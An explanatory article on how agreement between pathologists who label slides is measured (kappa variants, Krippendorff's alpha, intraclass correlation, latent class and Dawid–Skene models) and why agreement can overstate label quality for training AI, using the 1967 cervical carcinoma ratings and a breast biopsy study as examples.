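# Agreement between annotators in digital pathology, and what it says about labels for training AI

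## How pathology labels are collected and how agreement is measured

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue and cells. In digital pathology, a scanner turns each glass slide into an image file, which the pathologist reads on a screen instead of examining the slide under a microscope. Because the files are easy to share, people far from the laboratory can look at the same slide, and developers can use it to train artificial intelligence (AI) that finds tumours, grades them or counts cells. For most of that training, somebody has to label the images by recording which slides contain cancer, where the tumour ends, or which cells are dividing.

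Pathologists often disagree when they label the same slide, and they have measured this disagreement for decades. AI developers now use the same statistics as evidence that labels are good enough to train or evaluate a model. Agreement is some evidence of this, but annotators who trained at the same hospital, follow the same instructions or look at the same blurred scan may all make the same mistake, and shared mistakes raise agreement. How well these statistics indicate label quality depends on how people produced the labels and what each statistic measures.

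### What a pathologist reads and what a label records

Laboratory staff first fix the tissue in formaldehyde, embed it in wax, cut a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain it. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most of what surrounds them pink. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how pathologists then read the slide from low magnification to high. At 2 or 4 times, they look at architecture, such as whether a tumour has a smooth or ragged edge, where tissue has died and where cells crowd together. At 20 or 40 times, they can see single cells, the shape of their nuclei and any mitoses (cells dividing). A whole-slide image, the digital scan of an entire slide, stores several resolutions in one file so that the reader can zoom in the same way. The image can exceed 100,000 pixels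 on each side.

Pathologists rely on more than the slide. Dammak and colleagues point out that ulcerative colitis and a colitis associated with diverticula can look identical under the microscope, and that only the patient's history distinguishes them. An annotator who receives only an image doesn't have that history.

AI training uses four main types of label. The quickest to produce is the slide diagnosis, one category for the whole image, which developers can sometimes copy from the hospital's report. A copied label may be wrong for the slide, because the patient's diagnosis may rest on a different block of tissue. A second type, the outlined region, takes much longer. *Annotating for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Digital Pathology* (Montezuma, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes a Portuguese project that gave a slide diagnosis to 10,500 images of bowel tissue but fully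 outlined only about 1,000 of them. Outlining one slide took between 15 minutes and several hours. The team treated any unmarked tissue as free of tumour, so any tumour the annotator overlooked would enter training labelled as tumour-free.

To label cells, annotators mark each one with a point or a box and name its type, either across a slide or within a region of interest (ROI), a small area chosen for labelling. *Semantic annotation for computational pathology* (Wahab, Miligy and colleagues, 2022) describes a breast cancer project of the British consortium PathLAKE that collected labels for 509,591 cells and 194,717 regions with seven pathologists. The remaining type of label is a numerical score, such as the percentage of tumour cells that take up a stain. Tumour grades fall between a category and a number, because grade 3 is worse than grade 2 but nobody can say by how much.

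### How a platform assigns and merges labels

An annotation platform is web software on which many people view and label the same slide images. The project's organizer loads the images, sets the list of permitted labels and decides who receives which image. Sometimes everyone labels every image, but more often each image goes to a few people, and many go to only one person. Images labeled by one person can't be used to measure agreement. PathLAKE assigned slides to pairs of pathologists to compare their labels, mixed experience levels within its teams, and wrote a "data dictionary" that defined every type of cell and region. Shared definitions reduce disagreement, but if a definition is wrong, everyone who follows it will make the same mistake.

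A project must also decide whether annotators can see each other's marks. Matching labels reflect separate judgements if the annotators worked without seeing each other's marks, but otherwise a match may mean only that the second annotator saw no reason to object. Montezuma and colleagues used both arrangements in one project. For slide diagnoses, two pathologists rated each slide independently (the original hospital report could stand in for one of them), and a senior pathologist decided where they differed. For outlines, one pathologist drew and another rechecked the drawing. Rechecking helps catch omissions and saves the team from outlining every slide twice, but the share of outlines accepted this way does not measure independent agreement. Marks drawn by software raise the same problem. Wahab and colleagues warn that pathologists may tend to accept AI suggestions for the cells that people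 find hard to tell apart.

Projects that collect several labels for an item must then combine them into one. A majority vote selects the most frequent label. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, so that one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the majority is right 97% of the time. The gain shrinks as annotators share more errors, and it disappears if all three always err on the same slides. Some projects weight each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability, as the Dawid–Skene method does.

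Adjudication sends disputed items to another expert, the arbiter. This reserves limited expert time for hard cases, but under the usual rule the arbiter sees a slide on which the first two readers made the same mistake only if somebody has flagged it as complex. In discussion, as on a consensus panel, the annotators meet and agree on a label. They can exchange reasons, and they may notice that their definitions differ. Dammak and colleagues call this method expensive and time-consuming. It also replaces several labels with one, so a project that measures agreement has to store the independent labels before the meeting.

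### Agreement on categories

Percent agreement is the number of items to which two annotators gave the same label, divided by the number that both labelled. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. For example, two annotators who each label a random 90% of slides benign, without looking at them, will still agree on about 82% of the slides.

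Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For each category, the share of items that one annotator put there is multiplied by the share that the other put there, and pₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, and it can be negative. It suits two annotators and unordered categories, such as cell types.

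For ordered categories such as grades, ordinary kappa treats a dispute between grades 1 and 2 as no better than one between grades 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives every pair of categories a weight w that grows with the distance between them:

weighted κ = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × share expected by chance)

Linear weights are proportional to the number of steps between two grades, so a disagreement between grades 1 and 5 counts four times as much as one between adjacent grades. Quadratic weights square the number of steps, so the same disagreement counts sixteen times as much. Because most disagreements are between adjacent grades, quadratic weights usually give a higher kappa, and a weighted kappa is hard to interpret if the type of weighting isn't reported.

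Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Each item's score is the share of annotator pairs that agree. If four of five annotators call a cell mitotic, 6 of the 10 pairs agree and the item scores 0.6. The average score over all items replaces pₒ. The new pₑ is calculated by taking each category's share of all the labels, squaring the shares and adding them. The rest of the formula is unchanged. Fleiss's kappa requires unordered categories and the same number of labels on every item, but platforms often collect more labels for some items than others.

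Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, with more weight on items that have more labels, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. The user chooses how to measure disagreement: 0 or 1 for unordered categories, the squared difference for numerical scores, and a distance based on ranks for ordered categories. Alpha can use any item with at least two labels. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) compared the two statistics by simulation in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. When they deleted half the labels at random, Fleiss's kappa, which had to discard every incomplete item, was off by more than 20% in all three scenarios they tried, while alpha moved by less than 1%. Gaps on a real platform may not be random,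 and if annotators skip the images they find difficult, alpha will measure agreement on the easy ones.

The choice of distance between labels can affect measured agreement more than the choice of statistic. Zapf and colleagues had four senior pathologists rate the proportion of dividing cells in 50 breast cancer biopsies on a ten-level scale. All four picked the same level for only 10% of the biopsies. Alpha was 0.20 when the calculation treated the levels as unordered categories and 0.81 when it took their order into account, because the pathologists' ratings were seldom far apart.

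When annotators mark objects on an image, their labels can be compared only where they marked the same object. PathLAKE counted two points as the same cell if they were within 12 pixels of each other, or about 3 micrometres. Weighted kappa was 0.77 on cells that two pathologists had both marked. But one of the two had missed 34% of the cells, even inside boxes where the task was to mark everything. The kappa leaves out those cells, so on its own it makes the labels look better than they are.

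For this reason researchers often compare marks with the F1 score. With a marks that match, b that only one annotator made and c that only the other made,

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The formula doesn't need the number of spots that both annotators left blank, which nobody can count. For outlines, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. PathLAKE's pathologists reached only about 0.44 on the connective tissue around tumours, whose borders are hard to draw. Neither measure corrects for agreement that would occur by chance.

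### Agreement on numerical scores

For numerical scores the common choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, build it from a simple model. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, the item's own departure from that mean, the annotator's bias (a habit of scoring high or low) and random noise. Call the variance of the true differences between items T, the variance of the annotators' biases B and the variance of the noise R. There are then two versions:

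ICC for consistency = T / (T + R)

ICC for absolute agreement = T / (T + B + R)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can measure either consistency, which a constant gap between annotators doesn't affect, or absolute agreement, which the gap lowers. Suppose one annotator estimates the share of tissue occupied by lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) in five regions as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and a colleague gives 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The colleague's estimate is always ten points higher, so the ICC is 1.00 for consistency and 0.83 for absolute agreement.

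In practice the variances have to come from the data, through an analysis of variance. With n items and k annotators, the analysis yields a mean square for items, M(items), one for annotators, M(annotators), and one for whatever is left, M(rest). The estimate for consistency is

[M(items) − M(rest)] / [M(items) + (k − 1) × M(rest)]

and the one for absolute agreement has the extra term (k/n) × [M(annotators) − M(rest)] in the denominator. Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both. If they nearly coincide, the annotators probably have no large biases relative to one another; if consistency is clearly higher, they do, and a paper should give both figures. Krippendorff's alpha also works on numerical scores, but as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note, it does not separate systematic bias from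 random error.

A model that only has to rank patients can learn from consistent scores. Absolute agreement matters when doctors treat patients who score above a cut-off of 30%, because an annotator who habitually scores ten points higher or lower than others moves some patients across it.

Researchers must also choose whether the ICC describes the reliability of one annotator's score or of an average over several. Averaging reduces noise, so an ICC of 0.50 for single scores becomes 0.91 for the mean of ten annotators. Both figures can be correct for the same data, but only the first applies to a dataset that publishes one label per image from one person. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used. The ICC also rises when the items cover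 a wider range, because T grows, even if the annotators are no more careful.

All of these statistics can also measure how well an annotator agrees with themselves. The annotator labels the same images twice, preferably far enough apart to have forgotten them, and the two sets of labels are compared as if they came from two people. Someone who always calls borderline slides malignant will agree well with themselves but poorly with a more cautious colleague, which suggests that the two apply different criteria. Poor self-agreement suggests that the annotator was careless or that the images don't contain enough information to choose between the categories. Annotators can also repeat the same mistakes, so consistency doesn't show that their labels are correct.

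### What prevalence does to kappa

Kappa depends on how common the finding is, which causes particular trouble for AI datasets. The table below shows two annotators judging two sets of 100 slides, one balanced and one where the finding is rare. They agree on 90 slides in each set.

| | Balanced set | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "absent" | 45 | 85 |
| Only annotator 1 says "present" | 5 | 5 |
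| Only annotator 2 says "present" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "present" | 45 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| F1 for "present" | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the balanced set each annotator says "present" half the time, so pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and κ = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the other set each says "absent" for 90 slides, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

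The effect is just as large in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, passing 52 and failing one, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the 53 agreements to 27 passes and 26 failures and kept the seven disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

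Some statisticians regard this sensitivity to prevalence as a defect. Kappa's correction for chance treats annotators as if they guessed at their usual rates. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* repeats the objection that experts don't guess this way, and that two pathologists may call most slides benign because most slides are benign, yet get no credit for agreeing. Several alternatives are less sensitive to prevalence. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is 2pₒ − 1, which is 0.80 for both columns of the table. Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula for chance and gives 0.80 and 0.88, so the annotators score higher on the rare finding, even though they agree that it is present only half as often as they disagree about it. This is misleading if the dataset is meant to teach a model the rare finding. Kowalska and colleagues recommend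 the adjusted figures as a supplement to kappa, not a replacement, together with separate agreement for each category.

In a reader study, several pathologists read the same selected slides, often with about as many positive as negative cases. If such a study yields a kappa of 0.81, a developer might require at least 0.80 for new datasets. Two annotators who each correctly identify 95% of the slides with the finding and 95% of those without it, and whose errors are independent, would have a kappa of 0.81 when half the slides have the finding. With the same skill, their kappa would be 0.45 when 5% of the slides have it and 0.14 when 1% do, although their percent agreement would stay at 90.5%. They would therefore meet the developer's threshold on the first set and miss it on the other two.

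The low values do reflect a real problem with the labels. At 1% prevalence, only about 16% of the slides that either annotator labels "present" have the finding, even though the annotators are as good as before. Kappa depends on both the annotators and the mix of cases, so a value from one mix cannot be used to judge labels from another. The popular verbal scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", has the same limitation. A developer who needs a threshold has to set it for a sample with the dataset's own prevalence, look at the rare category separately, and include enough rare cases for a stable result. In the right-hand column of the table, moving one slide from "both present" to "both absent" lowers kappa from 0.44 to 0.39. Zapf and colleagues recommend a bootstrap confidence interval, which is found by recalculating the statistic on many random resamples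 of the items.

### Reliability and validity

Everything defined so far measures reliability, the degree to which annotators repeat each other or themselves. It doesn't measure validity, which is whether the annotators are right. Liljequist and colleagues show algebraically that adding the same constant to every annotator's bias leaves every mean square and every ICC unchanged. If the two annotators who counted lymphocytes had both scored 20 points higher on all five regions, their ICCs would still be 1.00 and 0.83. Similarly, two annotators who both mistake the same dying cell for a dividing one count as agreeing when kappa is calculated.

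Assessing validity requires information from outside the set of labels. Montezuma and colleagues consider patient outcomes probably the most valuable reference, but these take years to gather, and some patients are lost to follow-up. An additional stain or a molecular test can settle some questions sooner. Most projects instead use a reference standard made by other pathologists, who may be more experienced but have had much the same training.

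Disagreement between two annotators limits how accurate they can be on average. If they disagree on 10 of 100 slides, and each slide has one correct label, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 10, so their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because they could both be wrong on any of the 90 slides where they agree.

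## Seven pathologists and 118 cervical slides

When nobody knows the correct diagnoses, the labels are the only evidence of who is right. Statisticians have tried for decades to work out how much they can learn from labels alone, often using the same small dataset. It comes from a study that Nelson Holmquist, C. A. McMahan and O. Dale Williams published in 1967, in which seven pathologists separately classified slides of tissue from the uterine cervix. R Documentation's *Carcinoma*, a help page for the statistical language R, lists slide numbers from 1 to 126 with eight missing, which leaves 118.

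Becker and Agresti (1992), in *Log-Linear Modelling of Pairwise Interobserver Agreement on a Categorical Scale*, explain that each pathologist judged the most advanced lesion on the slide and chose one of five categories:

1. negative
2. atypical squamous hyperplasia (an overgrowth of abnormal-looking surface cells)
3. carcinoma in situ (cancerous cells that have not grown below the surface layer)
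4. squamous carcinoma with early stromal invasion (cancer that has begun to grow into the tissue beneath)
5. invasive carcinoma

The biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch reprinted the individual ratings in 1977, labelling the pathologists A to G. The statistician Alan Agresti and his co-authors analysed the ratings several times in the early 1990s. All seven pathologists rated all 118 slides, but the data include no reference standard.

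### What "moderate" agreement means

The table compares pathologists A and B. In *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement*, Agresti merged the last two categories because few slides fell into the fifth.

| | B: negative | B: hyperplasia | B: in situ | B: invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: negative | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A: hyperplasia | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| A: in situ | 0 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| A: invasive | 0 | 1 | 17 | 10 |

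A and B chose the same category for 75 slides, or 64%. Cohen's kappa is 0.49, and Agresti calls this "moderate".

The word comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), a few months before their paper on the cervical slides. They called kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, judged from patients' records how likely each patient was to have multiple sclerosis. They did not derive the cut-offs from the harm a wrong diagnosis does or from anything else.

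Other authors use different cutoffs and labels. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints the scale beside a 1991 version by Altman, who replaced "substantial" with "good" and called everything up to 0.20 "poor". The label also depends on the type of kappa. For A and B, kappa is 0.65 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights, because 40 of their 43 disagreements were between adjacent categories. Both values count as "substantial", while the unweighted kappa for the same ratings was "moderate".

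### What one kappa hides

An overall kappa is an average over categories, and some categories are much harder than others. Agresti calculated a separate kappa for each category by, in effect, reducing the ratings to that category or any other. For pathologists A and B, kappa was 0.78 for negative slides, 0.25 for atypical hyperplasia, 0.40 for carcinoma in situ and 0.44 for invasive cancer. The two could reliably recognise a normal slide, but when one chose hyperplasia, the other often chose something else.

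Ismail, Colclough and colleagues found the same pattern in a later British study, *Observer variation in histopathological diagnosis and grading of cervical intraepithelial neoplasia* (*BMJ*, 1989). They gave 100 consecutive cervical biopsies to eight pathologists from different hospitals, who had 19 years of experience on average. Cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) is abnormal growth of the surface cells that can precede cancer, and pathologists at the time graded it from I (mild) to III (severe). The eight could also classify a biopsy as normal, as showing harmless reactive changes such as inflammation, or as something else. They all received the same written definitions.

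Overall kappa was 0.36, which Ismail and colleagues called poor, though it counts as fair on Landis and Koch's scale. By category, it was 0.83 for invasive cancer, 0.50 for CIN III, 0.18 for CIN II and 0.17 for CIN I. The figure for invasive cancer is based on only 13 of the 800 readings, from two slides, whereas the pathologists chose CIN II 134 times and CIN I 92 times. When one pathologist chose CIN I, a colleague reading the same slide agreed only 27% of the time and chose a reactive change 40% of the time. The distinction between CIN I and reactive change mattered to patients because official advice was to treat CIN I as seriously as CIN III.

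A developer who looked only at the summary could easily miss how poorly the pathologists agreed on CIN I. The overall kappa was 0.78 with quadratic weights, and kappa for CIN was 0.66 with the three grades merged, but a model trained to recognise CIN I would learn from labels with a kappa of 0.17. Merging is reasonable if nobody needs the grade, and Ismail and colleagues proposed abolishing the three grades and adding a borderline category for patients who should have follow-up without treatment.

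The pathologists also rated their confidence in each reading from 0 to 100. Median confidence was 94 for invasive cancer and 70 for CIN I, so they had some idea of which diagnoses were less reliable. But confidence was an imperfect guide to agreement. Its median was 87 for reactive changes, although kappa for that category was only 0.43.

### Two reasons for disagreeing

Two pathologists may disagree because they can't tell two categories apart, or because they can but use different cutoffs. Agresti therefore divides agreement into two components, the distinguishability of the categories and the lack of bias between observers.

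To measure distinguishability, take two slides and suppose that each pathologist put one of them in category i and the other in category j. They may agree on which slide is which, or they may have them the opposite way round. The odds that they agree are

τ = (both said i × both said j) / (A said i and B said j × A said j and B said i)

For hyperplasia and carcinoma in situ, the table gives 7 × 36 / (14 × 2) = 9, so the odds are nine to one that A and B put the two slides in the same order. If they couldn't distinguish the categories at all, the odds would be even. Agresti also fitted a model to the whole table, which smooths out the small counts, and got odds of about 20 to one for each pair of neighbouring categories.

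Agresti uses "bias" to mean that observers use the categories at different rates. B put 69 slides in the carcinoma in situ category, and A put 38 there. In 31 of their 43 disagreements, B chose carcinoma in situ while A chose the category just below or just above. Agresti concluded that bias explained more of the disagreement between A and B than any inability to distinguish the categories.

The effect is even clearer when the five categories are reduced to two, with carcinoma in situ and everything worse counted as "carcinoma". B called 79 of the 118 slides carcinoma, including all 25 that F did. Their kappa is 0.23, the highest possible when their rates differ this much. The two never contradicted each other about which of two slides was worse, but F required more evidence before calling a slide carcinoma.

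Becker and Agresti used this distinction to reinterpret a 1982 analysis by the statistician H. J. A. Schouten, who had calculated kappa for every pair of pathologists on the yes/no scale. Schouten found that A, B, E and G agreed substantially with each other, C somewhat less with them, and D and F less still. Becker and Agresti used the original five categories instead and adjusted for how often each pathologist used them. Most of the differences between pairs then disappeared, though G still agreed best with the others and F worst. They suggested that the pathologists might become interchangeable if some of them shifted their ratings up or down.

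But if pathologist F relaxed their criteria to match B's, kappa would go up whether B had been right or had been overdiagnosing. Agresti warns that two observers may use the categories at the same rates and both still differ from the true rates.

Long after 1967, even well-trained pathologists still differed in how severe their diagnoses were. *Interobserver reproducibility of cervical cytologic and histologic interpretations* (2001) compared the original diagnoses in a large American trial with those of quality-control pathologists, who had not seen the originals. Kappa was 0.46 on 2,237 biopsies, and the pathologists at the clinical centres gave significantly more severe diagnoses than the reviewers.

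### Estimating the truth from the labels

A latent class model is an attempt to go further and estimate the correct labels, together with each annotator's error rates, from the pattern of agreement. It assumes that every slide belongs to one of a few hidden classes, for example "carcinoma" and "no carcinoma". Each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each label to slides of a given class. The probability of seeing a particular set of labels on a slide is then

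P(labels) = sum over classes of [share of slides in the class × product over annotators of P(annotator's label, given the class)]

The multiplication is valid only if annotators err independently within each class, meaning that once the class is known, one annotator's label doesn't help predict another's.

Fitting the model means finding the shares and probabilities that make the observed labels most likely. Each annotator's error rates would be easy to calculate if the true classes were known, and the classes would be easy to estimate if the error rates were known, but neither is. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a solution that alternates between estimating the two, and projects that collect labels online still use it. The yes/no ratings of the cervical slides can illustrate the steps.

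1. Start with a provisional answer for every slide, usually the majority vote. At least four of the seven pathologists said "carcinoma" on 59 slides, and most said "no" on the other 59.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates as if the provisional answers were true. A called all 59 provisional carcinomas carcinoma, and also 7 of the other slides. F called only 25 of the carcinomas carcinoma, but made no false alarms.
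3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each slide is a carcinoma. On seven slides A, B, E and G said "carcinoma" while C, D and F said "no". The "no" votes carry little weight, because C, D and F appear to miss many carcinomas (24%, 46% and 58% of them). Four false alarms on one slide would be a rare coincidence, so the probability of carcinoma comes out at 98%.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, counting a slide that is 98% likely to be carcinoma as 0.98 of a carcinoma, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

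This procedure is an example of the EM algorithm, with step 3 as the expectation step and step 2 as the maximisation step. With more categories, each annotator gets a full table of error rates, which can show that someone confuses hyperplasia with carcinoma in situ but never with a normal slide. The method also handles missing labels, because it leaves an annotator out of the product for any slide they didn't see.

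On these data the method gives nearly the same results as a majority vote. Only one slide changes appreciably after the first round, from "no" to about a one in five chance of carcinoma. The method still labels the seven disputed slides as carcinoma, as A, B, E and G did. These four outnumber the other three and agree with each other more closely. If the stricter pathologists, C, D and F, had the better criterion, the estimated error rates would be badly wrong, because the method would count them as having missed carcinomas that did not exist.

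### A third class of slides

A two-class model fits the seven pathologists' labels poorly. Agresti and Lang (1993), in *Quasi-Symmetric Latent Class Models, with Application to Rater Agreement*, point out that it predicts about 23 slides that all seven would call negative, when there were 34. A three-class model has a higher log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model assigns to the observed labels. *Diagnoses of carcinoma (sample data)*, a help page for the R package poLCA, which fits latent class models, gives −317.3 for two classes and −293.7 for three. The labels are therefore about 17 billion times more probable under the three-class model.

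A model with more classes always fits at least as well, and the third class adds eight parameters (its share of the slides and a probability for each pathologist). Akaike's information criterion penalizes added parameters, and lower values are better. It falls from 664.5 with two classes to 633.4 with three, then rises to 640.6 with four, for which the log-likelihood is −289.3. Three classes are the best of these choices by this criterion, although 118 slides are not many for a model with 23 parameters.

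Agresti and Lang preferred a simpler three-class model that has only ten parameters and fits nearly as well. The table gives its estimates of how likely each pathologist is to diagnose carcinoma in each class, and the number of slides on which each pathologist made that diagnosis.

| Pathologist | Slides called carcinoma | Class 1 (37% of slides) | Class 2 (20%) | Class 3 (43%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
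| B | 79 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| E | 71 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| A | 66 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| G | 66 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| C | 45 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| D | 32 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| F | 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Class 1 contains slides that nearly everyone calls negative, and class 3 contains slides that most call carcinoma, though D and F often don't. Class 2 contains about a fifth of the slides. On these, A, B, E and G usually diagnose carcinoma, and C, D and F almost never do. Seven slides have exactly that split, and under this model each has an 81% chance of being in class 2 and a 19% chance of being in class 3. In the two-class calculation, each had a 98% chance of being carcinoma.

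Class 2 may consist largely of slides near a boundary that the two camps draw in different places, rather than a third kind of disease. In the original five-point ratings, C and D chose atypical hyperplasia, one step below carcinoma in situ, for all seven slides. Agresti also warns against taking latent classes too literally.

What a project's labels mean can therefore depend on where it recruits its pathologists. If A, E and G had labelled the slides by majority vote, they would have called 67 of them carcinoma, whereas C, D and F would have called 34 carcinoma. The pairwise kappas are 0.70 to 0.81 in the first panel and 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, so a developer who wanted the highest agreement would choose the first. This might be the right choice, but the ratings don't show that a slide in class 2 is cancer.

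### When errors are not independent

The assumption of independence within a class can fail because some slides are harder than others. Suppose half of all tumours are easy and annotators miss 5% of them, while the other half are hard and annotators miss 45%. Each annotator misses 25% overall. If their errors were independent, two annotators would both miss the same tumour 6.25% of the time, but they actually do so 10.25% of the time because their misses cluster on the hard slides.

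Beath (2017), in *randomLCA*, explains that an ordinary latent class model needs many classes to describe such variation, and that these become difficult to interpret. The alternative is a random-effects model, which gives each slide a hidden score r, drawn from a normal distribution, in addition to its class. In the version that Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed in 1996, and applied to these same cervical slides,

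P(annotator j says "tumour", given class k and score r) = Φ(a + b × r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The values of a and b depend on the annotator and the class. A high r makes all the annotators with a positive b more likely to say "tumour" on that slide, so their errors can go together. The model now requires independence only among slides with the same class and the same score.

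With this added flexibility, several models that make different assumptions about how errors are correlated may fit the labels equally well and still give different error rates. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* shows that choosing the wrong model can bias estimates of both error rates and prevalence, and that the usual checks of fit may not reveal which model is wrong when each patient has only a few tests. An annotation project with three labels per image has the same problem.

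A more basic problem is that the statistics can mislead when annotators are all nearly certain to make the same mistake. In an invented example, 40 of 100 slides contain tumour and 60 are benign. In pool A, every annotator mistakes the same 15 benign slides for tumour, perhaps because they all learned from the same atlas, and errs independently on 2% of the other 85. In pool B, each annotator errs independently on 16.7% of all slides. Individual annotators are equally accurate in both pools, since those in pool A also average 16.7 errors, 15 shared and 1.7 independent.

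| | Pool A: shared errors | Pool B: independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 96.7% | 72.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Slides on which five annotators are unanimous | 92 | 40 |
| Accuracy of a five-person majority | 85.0% | 96.4% |

In pool A, two annotators always agree on the 15 look-alikes. On each of the other 85 slides, they agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961. They are therefore expected to agree on 15 + 81.7 = 96.7 of the 100 slides. Each annotator labels about 55 slides "tumour", so chance agreement is 0.551² + 0.449² = 0.505, and kappa is (0.967 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.93. In pool B, the probability of agreement is 0.833² + 0.167² = 0.722 on every slide, and kappa is 0.43.

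On the verbal scale, agreement is "almost perfect" in pool A and "moderate" in pool B. But after a majority vote among five annotators, pool A still has 15 wrong labels in 100, compared with about 4 in pool B. Sending disputed slides to an expert wouldn't fix pool A's labels either, because the five annotators would disagree on only about 8 slides, none of them look-alikes.

The Dawid–Skene method would estimate that the annotators in pool A are nearly perfect. It starts from the majority vote, which puts the 40 tumours and the 15 look-alikes together in a class of 55. Measured against that class, each annotator errs on about 2% of slides. With error rates that low, the method gives each of the 55 slides a probability of tumour close to 1, and the next round leaves this solution unchanged. More annotators from the same pool or more slides of the same kind would only strengthen it. Adding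 a third class would help little, because the annotators call the look-alikes tumour 100% of the time and real tumours 98% of the time, a difference too small to detect with 100 slides. The labels are almost exactly what excellent annotators would produce if there were 55 real tumours. In pool B, with enough slides, the method would correctly estimate error rates of about 17%.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) gives a general explanation. Under fairly broad conditions, the classes in a latent class model are in effect the ones that minimize the estimated error rates, so the true error rates are at least as high as the estimates. Adding random effects does not remove the bias if similar conditions hold among slides with the same hidden score.

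Real data with a known truth show how large the gap can be. In one of Spencer's examples, 666 people took three hearing tests and also had a definitive assessment. The latent class model estimated that the tests wrongly flagged 13%, 13% and 31% of people with normal hearing. The true figures were 40%, 36% and 54%. Another example is closer to pool A. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three differently worded questions, whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade, then checked the university's records. The model estimated that the first and third questions missed 2% and 1% of those who had, but they actually missed 26% and 25%. Many graduates gave the same false answer to both questions, and the model treated these consistent answers as true.

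An annotator who does not share the common mistake may get the lowest reliability estimate. If one member of a five-person panel from pool A recognised the look-alikes as benign and was otherwise as careful as the rest, the Dawid–Skene method would estimate that this person missed 28% of tumours, and would give their "benign" labels less weight. A project that removes annotators with low estimated reliability would then lose the only panel member who was right about those 15 slides. It would be safer to show the disputed slides to somebody from outside the pool, or to test the tissue in another way, before deciding whose labels to discard.

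## Breast biopsies read by 115 pathologists and an expert panel

The cervical slides had no reference standard, so nobody could check which of the seven pathologists who read them was right. In the Breast Pathology (B-Path) study, three specialists agreed on a reference label for each of 240 breast biopsies. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared those labels with the readings of 115 pathologists in ordinary American practice.

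The pathologists chose from 14 diagnostic terms on an online form, which the researchers grouped into four categories of increasing severity:

1. benign without atypia
2. atypia (an overgrowth of abnormal-looking cells in the milk ducts, which raises the risk of later cancer)
3. ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cancerous cells that have not spread beyond the ducts)
4. invasive carcinoma

Disagreement between pathologists over neighbouring categories can change a woman's treatment. If a pathologist mistakes her atypia for DCIS, for example, she may have unnecessary surgery, radiation or hormonal therapy.

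The researchers drew the biopsies at random from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, but chose a larger share of cases from the difficult categories than a laboratory would see. Atypia, for example, makes up 4 to 10% of breast biopsies in practice but 30% of the test cases. The selection had 72 benign cases, 72 of atypia, 73 of DCIS and 23 of invasive carcinoma, divided into four sets of 60. Each pathologist read one set, which gave 6,900 readings, or 27 to 30 for each case.

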